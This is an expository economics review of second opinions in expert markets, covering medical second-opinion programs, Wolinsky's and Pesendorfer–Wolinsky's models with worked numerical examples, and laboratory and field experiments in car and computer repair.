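Two American insurers required patients with back pain to see a physiatrist (a doctor of physical medicine and rehabilitation) before seeing a spine surgeon. This was a second opinion only in a loose sense, because patients saw the physiatrist before a surgeon had recommended anything. At the first insurer, the rate of surgery fell 29%, from 2.7 to 1.9 operations per 1,000 members. At the second, it rose 9% between 2008 and 2013, from 68 to 74 per 100,000 people.

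Neither study had a comparison group, so the general trend in surgery could account for either result, as with the early American programs. The caesarean trial, by contrast, had comparison hospitals that showed the trend.

Ferreira and colleagues point to two differences that might explain the results. The first insurer sent patients to physiatrists at centres that met its criteria, while the second accepted any physiatrist. The studies also covered different lengths of time. The second insurer's surgery rate was down by about 9% in 2011 but later rose above its starting level, so a study ending in 2011 would have shown only the reduction. The first insurer's figures stop in 2010, so they would not show a later rise. The requirement may only have delayed operations, since a patient with a bad back can put off surgery for years. This is not a concern with caesareans, because the baby will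 be born within a day or so either way.

If the two studies counted the same procedures, the first insurer's members also had four times as many operations to begin with (270 per 100,000 against 68), so there was more surgery to cut. New consultations with surgeons dropped by 48%, much more than operations did, so surgeons operated on a larger share of the patients they saw, roughly one for every two consultations instead of three for every eight. This suggests that physiatrists were diverting patients, many of whom a surgeon would not have operated on anyway. There is little sign that surgeons themselves had become more cautious.

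A German study in the review did have a comparison group. After a year, 44% of the patients who got a second opinion had had surgery, compared with 75% of matched patients who did not get one. But the patients who got second opinions had volunteered, and matching on age or diagnosis does not account for any doubts they already had about surgery.

### A Brazilian estimate of costs and benefits

In *Cost-effectiveness of a second opinion program on spine surgeries* (2023), Antonioli, Malheiro and colleagues evaluated the program at their own hospital, the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo. They followed 1,088 patients for whom another surgeon had recommended a spinal procedure. A physician who was not a spine surgeon examined each patient first, and only patients who might need surgery went on to the hospital's surgeons and a review board. The program recommended surgery for 377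 patients, injections for 49 and physiotherapy or similar care for 662. The first surgeons had recommended spinal fusion, which permanently joins vertebrae, for 737 patients, while the program recommended it for 65.

Two years later, 73.5% of the patients had improved by an amount that patients generally consider worthwhile. In the researchers' model, 65.8% would have improved that much with the treatment the first surgeon recommended, which would have cost $6,705 more per patient. The researchers estimated the 65.8% from patients who had the same type of operation at the hospital.

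For the 377 patients who had surgery, the model predicts almost the same result either way. The entire benefit comes from the other 711. Of these, 501 improved, and the model estimates that 412 would have improved after surgery. The estimate of 412 assumes that patients whom the program turned down for surgery would have done as well after surgery as similar patients whom it approved. If the program selects patients well, those it turned down would have done worse, and the model understates the benefit. But the analysis includes only patients who completed two years of follow-up. Some who were still in pain after physiotherapy may have gone to another surgeon and dropped out of the records, in which case the model overstates the benefit. The researchers tested how sensitive their result was to costs and probabilities, but this does not test the assumption about patients who were turned down.

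The model also assumes that every patient would otherwise have had the surgery first recommended. In the German study, only 75% of patients without a second opinion had surgery within a year. If the same were true in São Paulo, the saving would still be about $4,000, down from $6,705, even if the patients who declined surgery had cost nothing. The saving therefore looks fairly secure, but the improvement in health looks less certain. After two years, average quality of life was 0.79 among patients who had physiotherapy, compared with the model's estimate of 0.76 for surgery, on a scale where 1 is the best health.

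### Germany's statutory procedure

Germany gives patients with statutory health insurance a legal right to a second opinion before certain planned operations. In April 2026 the list had 13 entries, including artificial hips and knees, pacemakers and spinal surgery, according to junge Welt's *Bei Operationen könnte bald zweite Arztmeinung Pflicht sein*. Patients may decline the second opinion, but a doctor who recommends a listed operation must tell them about the right at least ten days before the operation.

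According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wissen für Patienten* (2026), the insurer pays for the second opinion, and the second doctor needs special qualifications and may not work in the first doctor's practice or clinic, or in the hospital where the operation is to take place. These rules remove the second doctor's most obvious financial reasons to favour surgery. However, the second doctor usually relies on the existing findings without carrying out a new examination, and so will probably miss anything the first doctor overlooked. Insurers may also pay for second opinions on other treatments through online portals, but the German consumer advice centre warns that these portals may tend to advise against expensive operations.

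In March 2026 a government-appointed commission proposed requiring second opinions before operations that can be planned well ahead. It was one of 66 proposals for statutory insurers, which faced a shortfall of more than €15 billion the following year (Lieber and Ries, *Ergebnisse der Gesundheits-Kommission*, 2026). The patient would still make the decision. Ferdinand Gerlach, the commission's deputy chair, argued that the change would also protect patients from "too much and the wrong medicine". Health minister Nina Warken said in April that she would adopt the idea for certain operations. The medical technology industry's association, BVMed, objected in its response to the draft law (*GKV-Finanzen*). Many of the listed operations use implants, so its members have an interest in the outcome.

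The caesarean trial is encouraging for this proposal, but the German procedure lacks two features that may have mattered there. The Latin American doctors had to defend their decision to a colleague in the same hospital, and both worked from the same written guidelines. A German surgeon may never hear what the second doctor advised, in which case he has less to fear from the check and less to learn from it. Germany could measure how well the requirement works without these features by introducing it region by region in random order and counting operations among everyone insured in each region. If it starts everywhere at once, researchers will again have to infer the effect by comparing before and after.

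## Customers who shop for a second opinion: Wolinsky's model and its tests

In the American insurance programs and the Latin American hospitals, second opinions were mandatory. A car owner with an expensive estimate decides for herself whether to try another garage, and she pays for the visit. If mechanics know she might go elsewhere, they may be honest even though no one requires a second opinion. In a 1993 article, Wolinsky modeled how far the prospect of a second opinion can keep experts honest, and most later models of shopping for opinions start from his.

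### Why complete honesty cannot last

A customer has a problem that is either minor or major, and she cannot tell which. Every expert can tell and offers both repairs. The major repair fixes either kind of problem, while the minor repair fixes only a minor one. The major repair costs the customer more and earns the expert more. After hearing a recommendation, she can accept it or pay a search cost to ask another expert, who does not know that she has already been elsewhere. An expert must fix any problem he is paid to fix, so he gains nothing by selling a minor repair for a major problem and can profit from lying only by calling a minor problem major.

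If every expert is honest, a customer who is told her problem is major knows that a second expert would say the same, so she doesn't pay to ask one. But then an expert who overstates a problem earns more and never loses a customer by it, so the experts won't all stay honest.

This argument holds whatever the size of the search cost, because a customer won't pay even one dollar to hear the same thing twice. Liu and Moriya (2025), in *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, call the result puzzling, since one would expect experts to become honest once second opinions are nearly free. Experts can become nearly honest in that case.

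Complete dishonesty, however, can last. If every expert calls every problem major, a second visit is again a waste of money, so nobody makes one and no expert has a reason to change.

### A simplified version with numbers

In the simplified version of Wolinsky's model below, prices are fixed and a customer visits at most two experts, as in *Beliefs, credence goods and information campaigns* (Colombo and Ursino, 2020). Half the customers have a minor problem, a major repair costs the customer 1,000 more than a minor one, and each expert overstates a minor problem with probability *x*.

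Take 200 customers. The 100 with a major problem all hear "major", and so do 100*x* of the 100 with a minor problem. A customer who hears "major" therefore has a minor problem with probability *x*/(1 + *x*). If she does, a second expert will admit it with probability 1 − *x* and save her 1,000. Her expected gain from a second visit is

**Gain = 1,000 × x(1 − x)/(1 + x).**

| Chance that an expert overstates a minor problem (*x*) | Chance that "major" is false | Chance that the second expert admits it | Gain from a second visit |
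|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 95% | 45 |
| 0.13 | 11.5% | 87% | 100 |
| 0.41 | 29% | 59% | 172 |
| 0.77 | 43.5% | 23% | 100 |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0 |

A second visit is worth little if experts rarely lie, because the first diagnosis was probably right, or if they nearly always lie, because the second expert will probably lie too. Its value peaks between these extremes, at about 172. If a search costs more than that, no customer searches, whatever the experts do, so every expert overstates every minor problem.

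At a search cost of 100, customers who hear "major" are indifferent between accepting and asking again at *x* ≈ 0.13 and at *x* ≈ 0.77. The indifference matters because the market can only settle if some of them search and others don't. If none searched, every expert would lie. If all searched, lying would lose experts so much business that they would stop, and then nobody would search.

Experts must also be indifferent between reporting a minor problem honestly and overstating it, and this determines how many customers search. If an expert earns 300 on a minor repair and 500 on a major one, after costs, overstating can earn him an extra 200, but he loses any customer who then goes elsewhere. At *x* = 0.13, the gain and the loss balance when 42% of the customers who hear "major" ask a second expert. At *x* = 0.77, they balance when 58% do.

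In both cases the second expert contradicts the first 10% of the time, because a customer is indifferent about seeking a second opinion only when her chance of saving 1,000 is worth exactly the 100 she pays. The nonconfirmation rate in such a market depends on the search cost and the price difference, and it is the same whether experts overstate 13% of minor problems or 77%. Counting contradictions, as advocates of the American programs counted unnecessary operations, would therefore not measure how dishonest the experts are.

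Second opinions benefit customers almost entirely because the possibility of one deters experts from lying. Without second opinions, half of customers would pay 1,000 too much, an average loss of 500. At *x* = 0.13 the average loss is 65, including search costs. A customer who has just heard "major" gains nothing, on average, by visiting a second expert, since the visit costs as much as it saves.

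The outcome at 0.77 looks unstable. If experts lied a little less, a second visit would be worth more than 100, more customers would make one, and lying would become less and less profitable until *x* fell to 0.13. If experts lied a little more, customers would stop searching and all experts would lie. The model doesn't cover how markets adjust, so this is a guess, but it suggests that a repair market will end up either fairly honest or thoroughly dishonest, and that either can happen with the same customers and prices.

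### When the second expert knows he is second

So far we have assumed that the second expert doesn't know he is second. If he knows, he can overstate without risk, as in *Doing Less for More*. Colombo and Ursino let the second expert find out with some probability. In the worked example, if he finds out half the time, a second visit is worth at most 86, so at a search cost of 100 nobody makes one and every expert lies. A car owner who begins with "the last garage said I need a new cooler" may lose the protection a second opinion would otherwise give her.

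A customer is safer if some experts are honest by nature, and Colombo and Ursino include such experts. Suppose that half of all experts never overstate, and that second experts never find out that they are second. If customers correctly believe that half are honest, the other half overstate 26% of minor problems, which brings the overall rate back to 13%. If customers wrongly believe that *no* expert is honest, the other half overstate only 13%, and the overall rate is 6.5%, because distrust keeps people searching. When second experts often do find out, total distrust is no longer best. Only an expert who is honest by nature will then give a truthful second opinion, and customers must believe that such experts exist before they will pay to look for one.

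Colombo and Ursino apply this to a campaign in the Swiss canton of Ticino. From February to October 1984, the campaign publicized figures suggesting that surgeons performed too many hysterectomies, and it advised women to get a second opinion. It reduced the hysterectomy rate. Surgeons may have become more careful because they expected more of their patients to check, as the model implies. But women who had seen the figures may also have simply declined the operation.

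### When experts make honest mistakes

The experts in the worked example never misdiagnose. Baumann and Rasch (2024), in *Second opinions and diagnostic uncertainty in expert markets*, allow diagnoses to be wrong. They find that if experts get better at recognising minor problems, fraud may increase enough to cancel the improvement, while customers search as much as before.

The numbers above help to explain why. Suppose experts honestly mistake 10% of minor problems for major ones, independently of each other. A customer doesn't care whether a false "major" is a mistake or a lie, so at a search cost of 100 she is still indifferent when a total of 13% of minor problems are overstated. Experts who correctly diagnose a minor problem therefore lie about it only about 3% of the time. If better training halves honest mistakes to 5%, lies rise to about 8% and the total stays at 13%.

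The result is much worse if both experts make the same mistakes. If 10% of minor problems look major to every expert, a second opinion never corrects these cases. A second visit is therefore worth less, and experts can lie more before customers start to search. With the same search cost, experts now lie about 17% of the minor problems they recognise, and the total share of minor problems called major is 25% instead of 13%. The extra 12 points come entirely from lying, since experts misdiagnose 10% of minor problems either way.

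Wolinsky noticed a different cost of honest mistakes. When experts can misdiagnose, one customer's searching harms the others, and prices tend to rise.

### Specialists and reputations

So far, an expert has been free to offer both repairs. Wolinsky showed that when customers search, experts may instead specialize in different levels of service.

Suppose some experts do only minor repairs and others do only major ones. The minor-repair experts have no reason to overstate a problem, because calling it major would send the customer and her money elsewhere. Customers go to them first, and go to a major-repair expert only if they are turned away. The major-repair experts therefore see only customers with major problems, so they have no reason to lie either. An optician who sells glasses and refers cataracts to a surgeon works roughly this way.

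The drawback is that everyone with a major problem pays for a second visit. In the worked example, half the customers pay 100 each, an average of 50 across all customers. At the same prices, this is a little less than the 65 they lose when experts offer both repairs. The arrangement would also work at search costs well above 172, because a customer whom the first expert has turned away goes to the second for a repair she needs, not in the hope of a different diagnosis.

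When search is too expensive, reputation has to keep experts honest instead. Fong, Liu and Meng (2018), in *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets*, describe Wolinsky's model of reputation, in which customers live for two periods, leave the choice of treatment to the expert, accept whatever bill he presents, and judge him by their own past experience. This disciplines experts only weakly, because a customer who cannot tell whether her last repair was necessary can do little more than hold a large bill against the expert, and an honest expert sometimes has to present one too.

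In Fong and colleagues' own model, customers may refuse treatment, and everybody can see what happened to earlier customers. If there is only one expert, refusing treatment is the only way to check on him. A patient whose doctor recommends knee surgery can try rest and exercise instead, and if the pain goes away, the doctor lied and loses all his future business. If the knee really is torn, the patient suffers because it goes untreated. With several experts, a patient can check by getting a second opinion and still have the knee treated. Conflicting recommendations expose the liar, who leaves the market.

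This arrangement requires experts who care about future business, and low search costs. Competing experts in this model must also lie occasionally, because otherwise no customer would search. By contrast, a lone expert who cares enough about the future is honest, even though his patients' knees go untreated as a result.

We should be careful about applying this to medicine. Experts in the model diagnose perfectly, so a contradiction proves that someone lied. In practice honest doctors sometimes contradict each other, and a market that punished every contradiction would drive out honest doctors as well as dishonest ones.

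### Other reasons to shop around

In Wolinsky's model, customers search only to catch a lie. Real customers also want an expert who suits them, such as a doctor who listens or a builder who can come on Tuesday. Liu and Moriya add this motive to the model, and complete honesty can then last, which it cannot in Wolinsky's version, because customers who trust every expert still search for one who suits them and discover lies in the process.

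In a simplified example, there are many experts, and how well an expert suits a customer is worth between 0 and 800 to her, with every value equally likely. If each search costs her 100, she stops once she finds an expert whose fit is worth at least 400. Half of customers stop at the first expert, so half of all visits come from customers who have already been elsewhere. An honest expert earns 300 from each customer with a minor problem who likes him enough to stop searching. If he overstates the problem, he earns 500, but only from customers on their first visit, since the rest have already heard "minor" from someone else. That averages 250 per customer, so he earns more by being honest.

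If a website screens out every expert worth less than 400 to the customer, customers are better matched, and 71% of them stop at the first expert. An expert who overstates then averages about 354, more than the 300 he gets by being honest, and the honest market collapses. Liu and Moriya name HomeAdvisor and ZocDoc as platforms that improve matching in this way. Their result depends on experts knowing how customers found them and what they are likely to do next, and I would want to see evidence of that before blaming the website.

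When experts set their own prices, a lower search cost can also increase both prices and overstated diagnoses. *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which some customers visit every expert at no cost and the others pay for each visit after the first. Where lying is rare, a lower search cost mostly sharpens competition between the honest experts, which makes honesty less profitable. But once the search cost is low enough, competition makes minor and major treatments equally profitable, so experts gain nothing by lying and all of them are honest. The claim that any search cost rules out honesty therefore depends on fixed prices and interchangeable experts. Those assumptions are reasonable for a hospital with a regulated fee schedule but much less so for a garage.

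Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, are more pessimistic. They model two suppliers who charge the same hourly price and customers who differ in search costs and patience. They find that fraud never disappears, and that how much a supplier commits depends on the lengths of both suppliers' queues. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, provide some evidence that idle capacity matters. In their Swiss experiment, dentists with shorter waits for an appointment recommended significantly more unnecessary treatment.

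### Selling too little first

All these models assume that an expert has to fix the problem, which rules out undertreatment. *Doing Less for More* drops that assumption. A car needs a new engine, but an opportunistic mechanic recommends new wiring. The owner accepts because wiring is cheap. When the car fails again, she returns to him because that is easier than finding a new mechanic, and he sells her the engine. In the worked example, he makes 800 instead of 500. He may also sell an engine to an owner who needs only wiring.

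Customers in this market can be worse off when more experts are honest, because they become readier to accept what they are told and the remaining opportunists take advantage of it, much as in Colombo and Ursino's example of the trusting public. But the two models differ on what the second expert should know. *Doing Less for More* finds that customers benefit when experts can see a customer's earlier diagnoses, because this reduces undertreatment. In the worked example, searching is pointless if the second expert knows about the first visit. Whether a patient should bring her file depends on which fraud she has more reason to fear, but patients usually have to bring it anyway, because a doctor without the scans will make more mistakes.

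### Experts who sell only second opinions

If the second expert also wants to sell the repair, a customer could instead consult one who doesn't do repairs. Sarvary's *Temporal Differentiation and the Market for Second Opinions* (2002) examines why some advisers sell only second opinions, and charge more for them. One of its examples is The Devil's Advocate, a business organised like a law firm that reviews other lawyers' cases and fees but has no litigation practice of its own.

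In his model the less accurate adviser sells a first opinion to every client, and some clients then buy a second from the more accurate one at a higher price. A patient who hears that her headache needs only rest goes home, but one who hears that she needs brain surgery will pay a good deal for the best neurologist she can find. Both advisers do well because they sell to the same client at different times instead of undercutting each other. This arrangement doesn't arise in accounting, where firms compete so hard for a client's first audit that they cut the price almost to cost, and charge no more for the second.

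The value of such an opinion comes from the second doctor's greater skill. Suppose half of patients have the serious disease, and the first doctor is right 80% of the time and the second 90%, whichever disease the patient has. Patients who hear "serious" go to the second doctor and do what she says. The share who end up with the wrong answer falls from 20% to 15%, and only half the patients pay for the better doctor. If the second doctor were no better than the first, the share would stay at 20%. Sarvary's model also includes how far the advisers' judgements depend on each other, but in this example the 15% is the same however correlated their errors are, because patients follow the better doctor.

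### The laboratory

Models like Wolinsky's are hard to test in real markets because researchers rarely know what the customer needed. In a laboratory, researchers set the customer's need themselves. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, compared experimental markets with and without the option to buy a second opinion, and varied how much a second opinion cost. Their experts could sell a more expensive treatment than the customer needed. The theory they tested is essentially the worked example above, with no experts who are honest by nature and no way for the second expert to know that he is second.

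The chance to get a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment, in line with the theory. Lowering the search cost led customers to buy significantly more second opinions but did not reduce overtreatment further.

That second finding fits the theory poorly. If the search cost in the worked example is halved from 100 to 50, experts in the fairly honest outcome should overstate about 6% of minor problems instead of 13%, while the share of customers who search barely changes, from 42% to 41%. Mimra and colleagues found roughly the opposite. In the model's fragile outcome, customers do search more (62% instead of 58%), but experts also lie more (89% instead of 77%).

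The model makes the odd prediction that cheaper search changes the experts' behaviour but not the customers'. This is because the share of customers who search has to keep the experts indifferent between cheating and being honest, and the experts' earnings haven't changed. Most people buy more of something when it gets cheaper, and the participants likewise searched more. Colombo and Ursino reanalysed the data and found that their own model, which includes honest experts and beliefs about them, fits better. It is probably closer to the truth, since some people won't cheat even in a laboratory. But they estimated its unobservable parameters from the same data, and a model with more of these parameters will usually fit better.

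Whether second opinions were worth their cost is less clear. In the 2014 working paper, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel's *Second Opinions in Markets for Expert Services*, customers saved more on unnecessary treatment than they spent on searching. In the published version, efficiency improved only when search costs were low. A payer applying this result would need to know whether the cost of a real second opinion counts as low, and $565 for an online consultation doesn't seem to.

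### Broken computers in four German cities

In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) studied the question in computer repair shops in Berlin, Bonn, Cologne and Munich. They bought refurbished desktop computers worth about €750 each and destroyed two memory modules in each with a voltage surge, so the computers would not start. Their university's IT department thought an expert should find the fault in under ten minutes. Seven students posing as customers took the computers to 103 shops, visiting each once, and asked for a repair.

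The researchers randomly assigned the shops to three groups. In the first, the customer said only that he had bought the computer used and it didn't start. In the second, he added that another shop had found a hardware problem, which was correct, and that he wanted a second opinion. In the third, he said that the other shop had found a hardware problem that was beyond repair, which was false. The customer always left before the shop gave a diagnosis. The researchers later dropped two shops that dealt only with software.

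| What the customer said | Shops | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about another shop | 33 | 76% | €189 |
| Another shop found a hardware problem | 34 | 68% | €212 |
| Another shop found it beyond repair | 34 | 79% | €242 |

Mentioning another opinion made no significant difference to the repair rate, but with so few shops, only a large effect would have been detectable. For the two second-opinion groups combined, the effect on the repair rate could plausibly be anything from 20 percentage points worse to 16 points better. Customers who mentioned another opinion did pay more, by about 21% on average, and this difference is statistically significant. Most of the increase came from the group with the false diagnosis, who paid 28% more than customers who said nothing.

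Bindra and colleagues suggest that shops already expect customers to compare, so the announcement told them only that they were the second expert and that this customer would probably accept. They also suggest that a customer who repeats a wrong diagnosis sounds as if he knows nothing about computers, which would explain why the false diagnosis led to higher prices. A third possibility is that the shops charged for extra care. If another shop has called a machine irreparable, a technician might reasonably expect a hard job and spend longer on it.

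The experiment does not show that second opinions are useless, because every shop in it worked in a market where customers could go elsewhere. It therefore cannot measure the value of having that option, only the effect of telling a shop that one has already used it. The customer in the experiment had also handed over the computer and left, whereas Wolinsky's customer hears the recommendation and can still refuse it. The laboratory result is better evidence about the value of being able to go elsewhere, while the German experiment is better evidence about what to tell a shop.

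About a quarter of the shops failed to repair the computer. The researchers attributed this to incompetence rather than cheating, since almost anyone can open a repair shop. But some of those technicians may have had the skill to find a dead memory module and not spent the ten minutes looking. Wolinsky's model rules this out because it assumes that every expert who sees a customer knows what is wrong.

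## Hidden diagnostic effort: the Pesendorfer–Wolinsky model and what clinicians do

A mechanic who has only glanced at the puddle under a car can sincerely recommend a new cooler, but he is reporting a hunch and hasn't made the diagnosis the owner wanted.

The usual remedy for lying is to equalize markups (the price minus the cost of the repair). A garage that earns the same markup on a gasket as on a cooler gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call equal markups necessary for serious diagnosis, but they are not enough when diagnosis takes work. A mechanic who earns 300 whichever part he fits can spend an hour, worth 60 to him, finding out which part the car needs, or he can guess and keep the 60. He will look only if a correct diagnosis pays better than a guess. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model it can, because customers may get a second opinion.

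### Why two matching diagnoses prove effort

In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, experts compete by offering contracts, and a customer can consult several of them. An expert can learn what she needs only through costly effort, which she cannot observe. The model assumes a continuum of possible problems. As Liu and Ma explain in *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods* (2022), an expert who has not made the effort therefore has practically no chance of naming the right problem and no chance of naming the same wrong one as another expert. If two experts agree, both must have made the effort, and the customer can pick either at random to do the work.

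In the Pesendorfer–Wolinsky model, two wrong diagnoses never match, so a client whose experts agree can be sure they are right. In the earlier yes/no example, two wrong answers always matched, so independent experts who agreed still had a 6% chance of being wrong.

The simplified version below keeps these features but starts with a fixed price. A working car is worth 1,000 to its owner, over and above what the repair costs the garage. Each visit to a garage costs her 100. Inspecting the car costs the mechanic 60 and reveals the fault for certain, but the owner can't see whether he does it. If he doesn't, he always names the wrong part. The owner can then let him fit the part he names, for a markup of 300, or drive to another garage, where the mechanic doesn't know about the first visit. She pays for the repair even if the car still leaks.

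As with the liars in Wolinsky's model, the market can work only if some mechanics guess and some customers check. If no mechanic inspected, customers would not come.

Let *g* be the share of mechanics who guess. A customer who accepts the first recommendation gets the wrong repair with probability *g*, an expected loss of 1,000*g*. A customer who checks keeps visiting garages until two name the same part. If the first mechanic was right, she needs to find one more careful mechanic, and if he was wrong she needs two, which works out at (1 + *g*)/(1 − *g*) further visits on average. She is indifferent between the two plans when

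**1,000g = 100 × (1 + g)/(1 − g).**

This holds when 13% of mechanics guess, and again when 77% do. These numbers match the example of Wolinsky's model because replacing lies with guesses leaves the equation unchanged. The outcome at 77% is fragile for the same reason as before, and customers again never check if a visit costs more than about 172.

The mechanics must also be indifferent between inspecting the car and guessing. Both a careful mechanic and a guesser earn 300 from a customer who accepts the first recommendation. From a customer who checks, the guesser earns nothing, because nobody will confirm his answer. The careful mechanic's answer will eventually be confirmed, and he then gets the job half the time, earning 150 on average. The inspection therefore pays for itself only if checkers account for at least 40% of visits. Since a checker makes 2.3 visits on average and everybody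 else makes one, this threshold is reached when 22% of customers check.

About 10% of cars end up with the wrong part, all belonging to customers who did not check. A customer who visited two garages would get different answers 24% of the time. She would then know that at least one garage had guessed, but not which one.

### What a price war does to effort

When a customer checks, two mechanics inspect her car but only one gets paid. If the markup is below 120, twice the cost of an inspection, a careful mechanic loses money even when every customer checks. All the mechanics then guess, and customers stay at home. The table shows what happens at higher markups when garages cannot undercut each other.

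| Markup | Customers who check | Visits per customer | Gain per customer | Garages' profit per customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 100% | 2.3 | 650 | 0 | 650 |
| 200 | 39% | 1.5 | 570 | 121 | 691 |
| 300 | 22% | 1.3 | 470 | 233 | 703 |
| 600 | 10% | 1.1 | 170 | 541 | 711 |

The share of mechanics who guess depends only on the search cost, so it is 13% at every markup of 120 or more. A higher markup raises the total because mechanics with more to lose need less checking, so fewer customers pay for extra visits and mechanics repeat fewer of each other's inspections. The total still never reaches 840, the amount the market would produce if every mechanic inspected and every customer visited only one garage.

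If the garages set their own prices and all charge a markup of 300, one of them can cut its markup to 290. A customer with two matching diagnoses will buy from the cheaper garage, so that garage now wins every customer whose second diagnosis matches its own, instead of half of them. If customers otherwise behave as before, its profit per visit from a careful inspection rises from 180 to 230. Customers also have no reason to take the low price as a sign of carelessness, because a careful inspection now earns this mechanic more than it earns his rivals.

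The other garages will follow, and the same argument applies at 290, 200 and 125. Once the markup falls below 120, nobody inspects. Each cut makes sense for the garage that makes it, but together the cuts use up the profit that paid for diagnosis. The price war starts because second opinions are informative. After two matching diagnoses the customer knows exactly what she needs, so she can choose a garage on price alone, even a discounter who has never diagnosed anything.

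Charging separately for the diagnosis does not solve this problem, because a mechanic collects the fee whether he looks or guesses. A fee of 60 would also raise the cost of each visit from 100 to 160, close to the 172 at which customers stop checking. To make effort worthwhile, a payment must depend on the diagnosis being right, or at least on someone else reaching the same one, as bonuses for agreement do.

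Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find that the market falls short of the second best, the best outcome attainable while effort remains hidden. An earlier version of the paper, *Second Opinions and Price Competition Inefficiency in the Market for Expert Advice* (1998), examined several kinds of contract and found that the market fell short under all of them. Under some there were no gains from trade, as in the example once the markup drops below 120. Effort disappears all at once in the example because every mechanic has the same costs and can save the same 60 by skipping the effort.

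Their second result is that limiting price competition through price controls raises welfare. In the example, a minimum markup of 300 stops the garage that wanted to charge 290, so careful diagnosis survives. Welfare here is the customers' gain plus the experts' profit, and the table shows that the two do not move together. The total is highest at a high markup, but customers do best at 120, the lowest markup at which any garage will diagnose carefully. At 600 they keep less than a quarter of the gain. A regulator who wanted to help customers would need to know what diagnosis costs, but the experts, who know this best, have an incentive to overstate it.

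The model offers a defence of minimum fees for lawyers or doctors, which critics usually attack as a way for a profession to protect its income. The defence holds only where diagnosis is costly and hidden and customers compare opinions. If nobody checks, a high fee gives experts no reason to make an effort, since a guesser earns it as easily as a careful expert.

### If careless experts make the same mistake

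The argument depends on careless experts never giving the same wrong answer. Suppose instead that all careless mechanics who glance at a particular car blame the same wrong part. For example, water from a split hose runs along the frame and drips below the cooler, so they all recommend replacing the cooler. The misleading sign differs from car to car, so customers can't protect themselves by distrusting one particular diagnosis. Two matching answers may then come from two mechanics who inspected the car or from two who only glanced at it.

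The customer's best way to check is to visit a second garage, and a third if the first two disagree. If 20% of mechanics guess, this reduces her risk of a wrong repair from 20% to 10.4%, the same as a majority vote of three independent experts. The reduction is worth 96 to her, but the extra visits, 1.32 on average, cost 132. Checking isn't worthwhile at this search cost for any other share of guessers either. A visit would have to cost less than about 73, compared with 172 when careless mechanics never agree. At a search cost of 100, no customer checks, so no mechanic inspects, and the market fails even with a fixed markup of 300.

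At a search cost of 50, some customers would check again. But a mechanic who guesses now sometimes gets the job because another guesser confirms his answer, so he gains less by inspecting. The lowest markup at which anyone inspects rises from 120 to about 149.

The model assumes that two careless experts will never give the same diagnosis. This is nearly true if they guess at random. Liu and Ma observe that one dashboard warning light may come on for over ten different faults, from a loose fuel cap to a failed catalytic converter, and two mechanics who each picked one of a dozen faults at random would agree only about 8% of the time. But careless experts name whatever fault is common or looks familiar, so their diagnoses often match. A customer who knows the usual diagnosis can therefore treat an unusual one as good evidence that the expert looked.

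The second expert must also not know what the first one said. If the customer reveals the first diagnosis, the second expert can repeat it without inspecting the car, and the two will match. In the German procedure, the second doctor usually works from the existing findings. If he also reads the first doctor's recommendation, his agreement is not evidence that he made any effort of his own.

Another assumption in the model is that a careful expert is always right. Real experts make mistakes even when they are careful, so two careful experts will sometimes disagree about a hard case, and the customer will suspect that one of them was lazy. She then pays for further visits, and careful experts lose some of the reward for their care.

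In the model, the expert also keeps his fee when the repair fails. Liu and Ma divide the literature on credence goods into models where the expert must fix the problem he is paid to fix, as in Wolinsky's, and models where the customer can verify only which treatment she received. They put costly hidden diagnosis, including Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's version, in the second group. A garage that had to keep working until a leak stopped would pay for its own failed repairs, so it would have a reason to inspect the car even if its customers never got a second opinion.

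### Paying for effort without a second diagnosis

Bester and Dahm ask whether the customer's own experience can replace the second expert. In their model she needs either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and the expert can invest in a diagnosis that imperfectly indicates which one she needs. If he tries the cheap treatment and it fails, only she can tell. Payment therefore has to depend on what she reports, which they call subjective evaluation. But if she pays less after a failure, she might be tempted to report one that didn't happen.

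A contract can remove the temptation by charging the customer for a complaint. Suppose half of all cars need the expensive repair, and an inspection, which again costs the mechanic 60, shows for certain which repair a car needs. The cheap repair costs the garage 200 and sells for 600, and the expensive one costs 700 and sells for 950. If the customer reports that the cheap repair failed, the garage must do the expensive one for a further 400, which is 300 less than that repair costs the garage.

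| What the mechanic does | Garage's average profit per car |
|---|---|
| Always tries the cheap repair first | 250 |
| Always sells the expensive repair | 250 |
| Inspects, then does the repair the car needs | 265 |

The mechanic does best by inspecting, and the customer by telling the truth. A false complaint would cost her 400 for an unnecessary repair, and staying silent about a real failure would leave her with a broken car.

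Bester and Dahm show that a contract of this general kind can always achieve the first best, the outcome with nothing hidden, if the parties do not discount the future. With discounting it works in fewer cases, because the second repair comes later and the garage's loss from a bad guess has less effect on its decision today. They also find that the first best can be achieved if one expert diagnoses and another treats.

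This approach suits car repair, because bad work becomes obvious within days. It is less suited to medicine, where many complaints clear up whatever the doctor did, and a patient whose cancer was missed may feel healthy when asked for her evaluation. Back pain falls somewhere between these cases.

The other expert can also take over the case. *Information acquisition, referral, and organization* (Grassi and Ma, 2016) studies two experts who can refer clients to each other for a fee. Clients pay a fixed price, and half have easy cases and half complicated ones. The first expert has lower costs on easy cases and the second on complicated ones. Neither knows which kind a client has without making an effort to find out, and nobody else can see that effort or what it revealed.

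Suppose the price is 260. An easy case costs the first expert 100 and the second 150, while a complicated case costs the first 300 and the second 250. If the first expert treats every client without a diagnosis, he earns 60 per client on average. If he diagnoses them first, he can keep the easy cases, earning 160 on each, and refer the complicated ones to the second expert, who will pay him up to 10 for each. His average then rises to as much as 85, so diagnosis is worth up to 25 per client to him. It also sends complicated cases to the expert who can treat them at lower cost.

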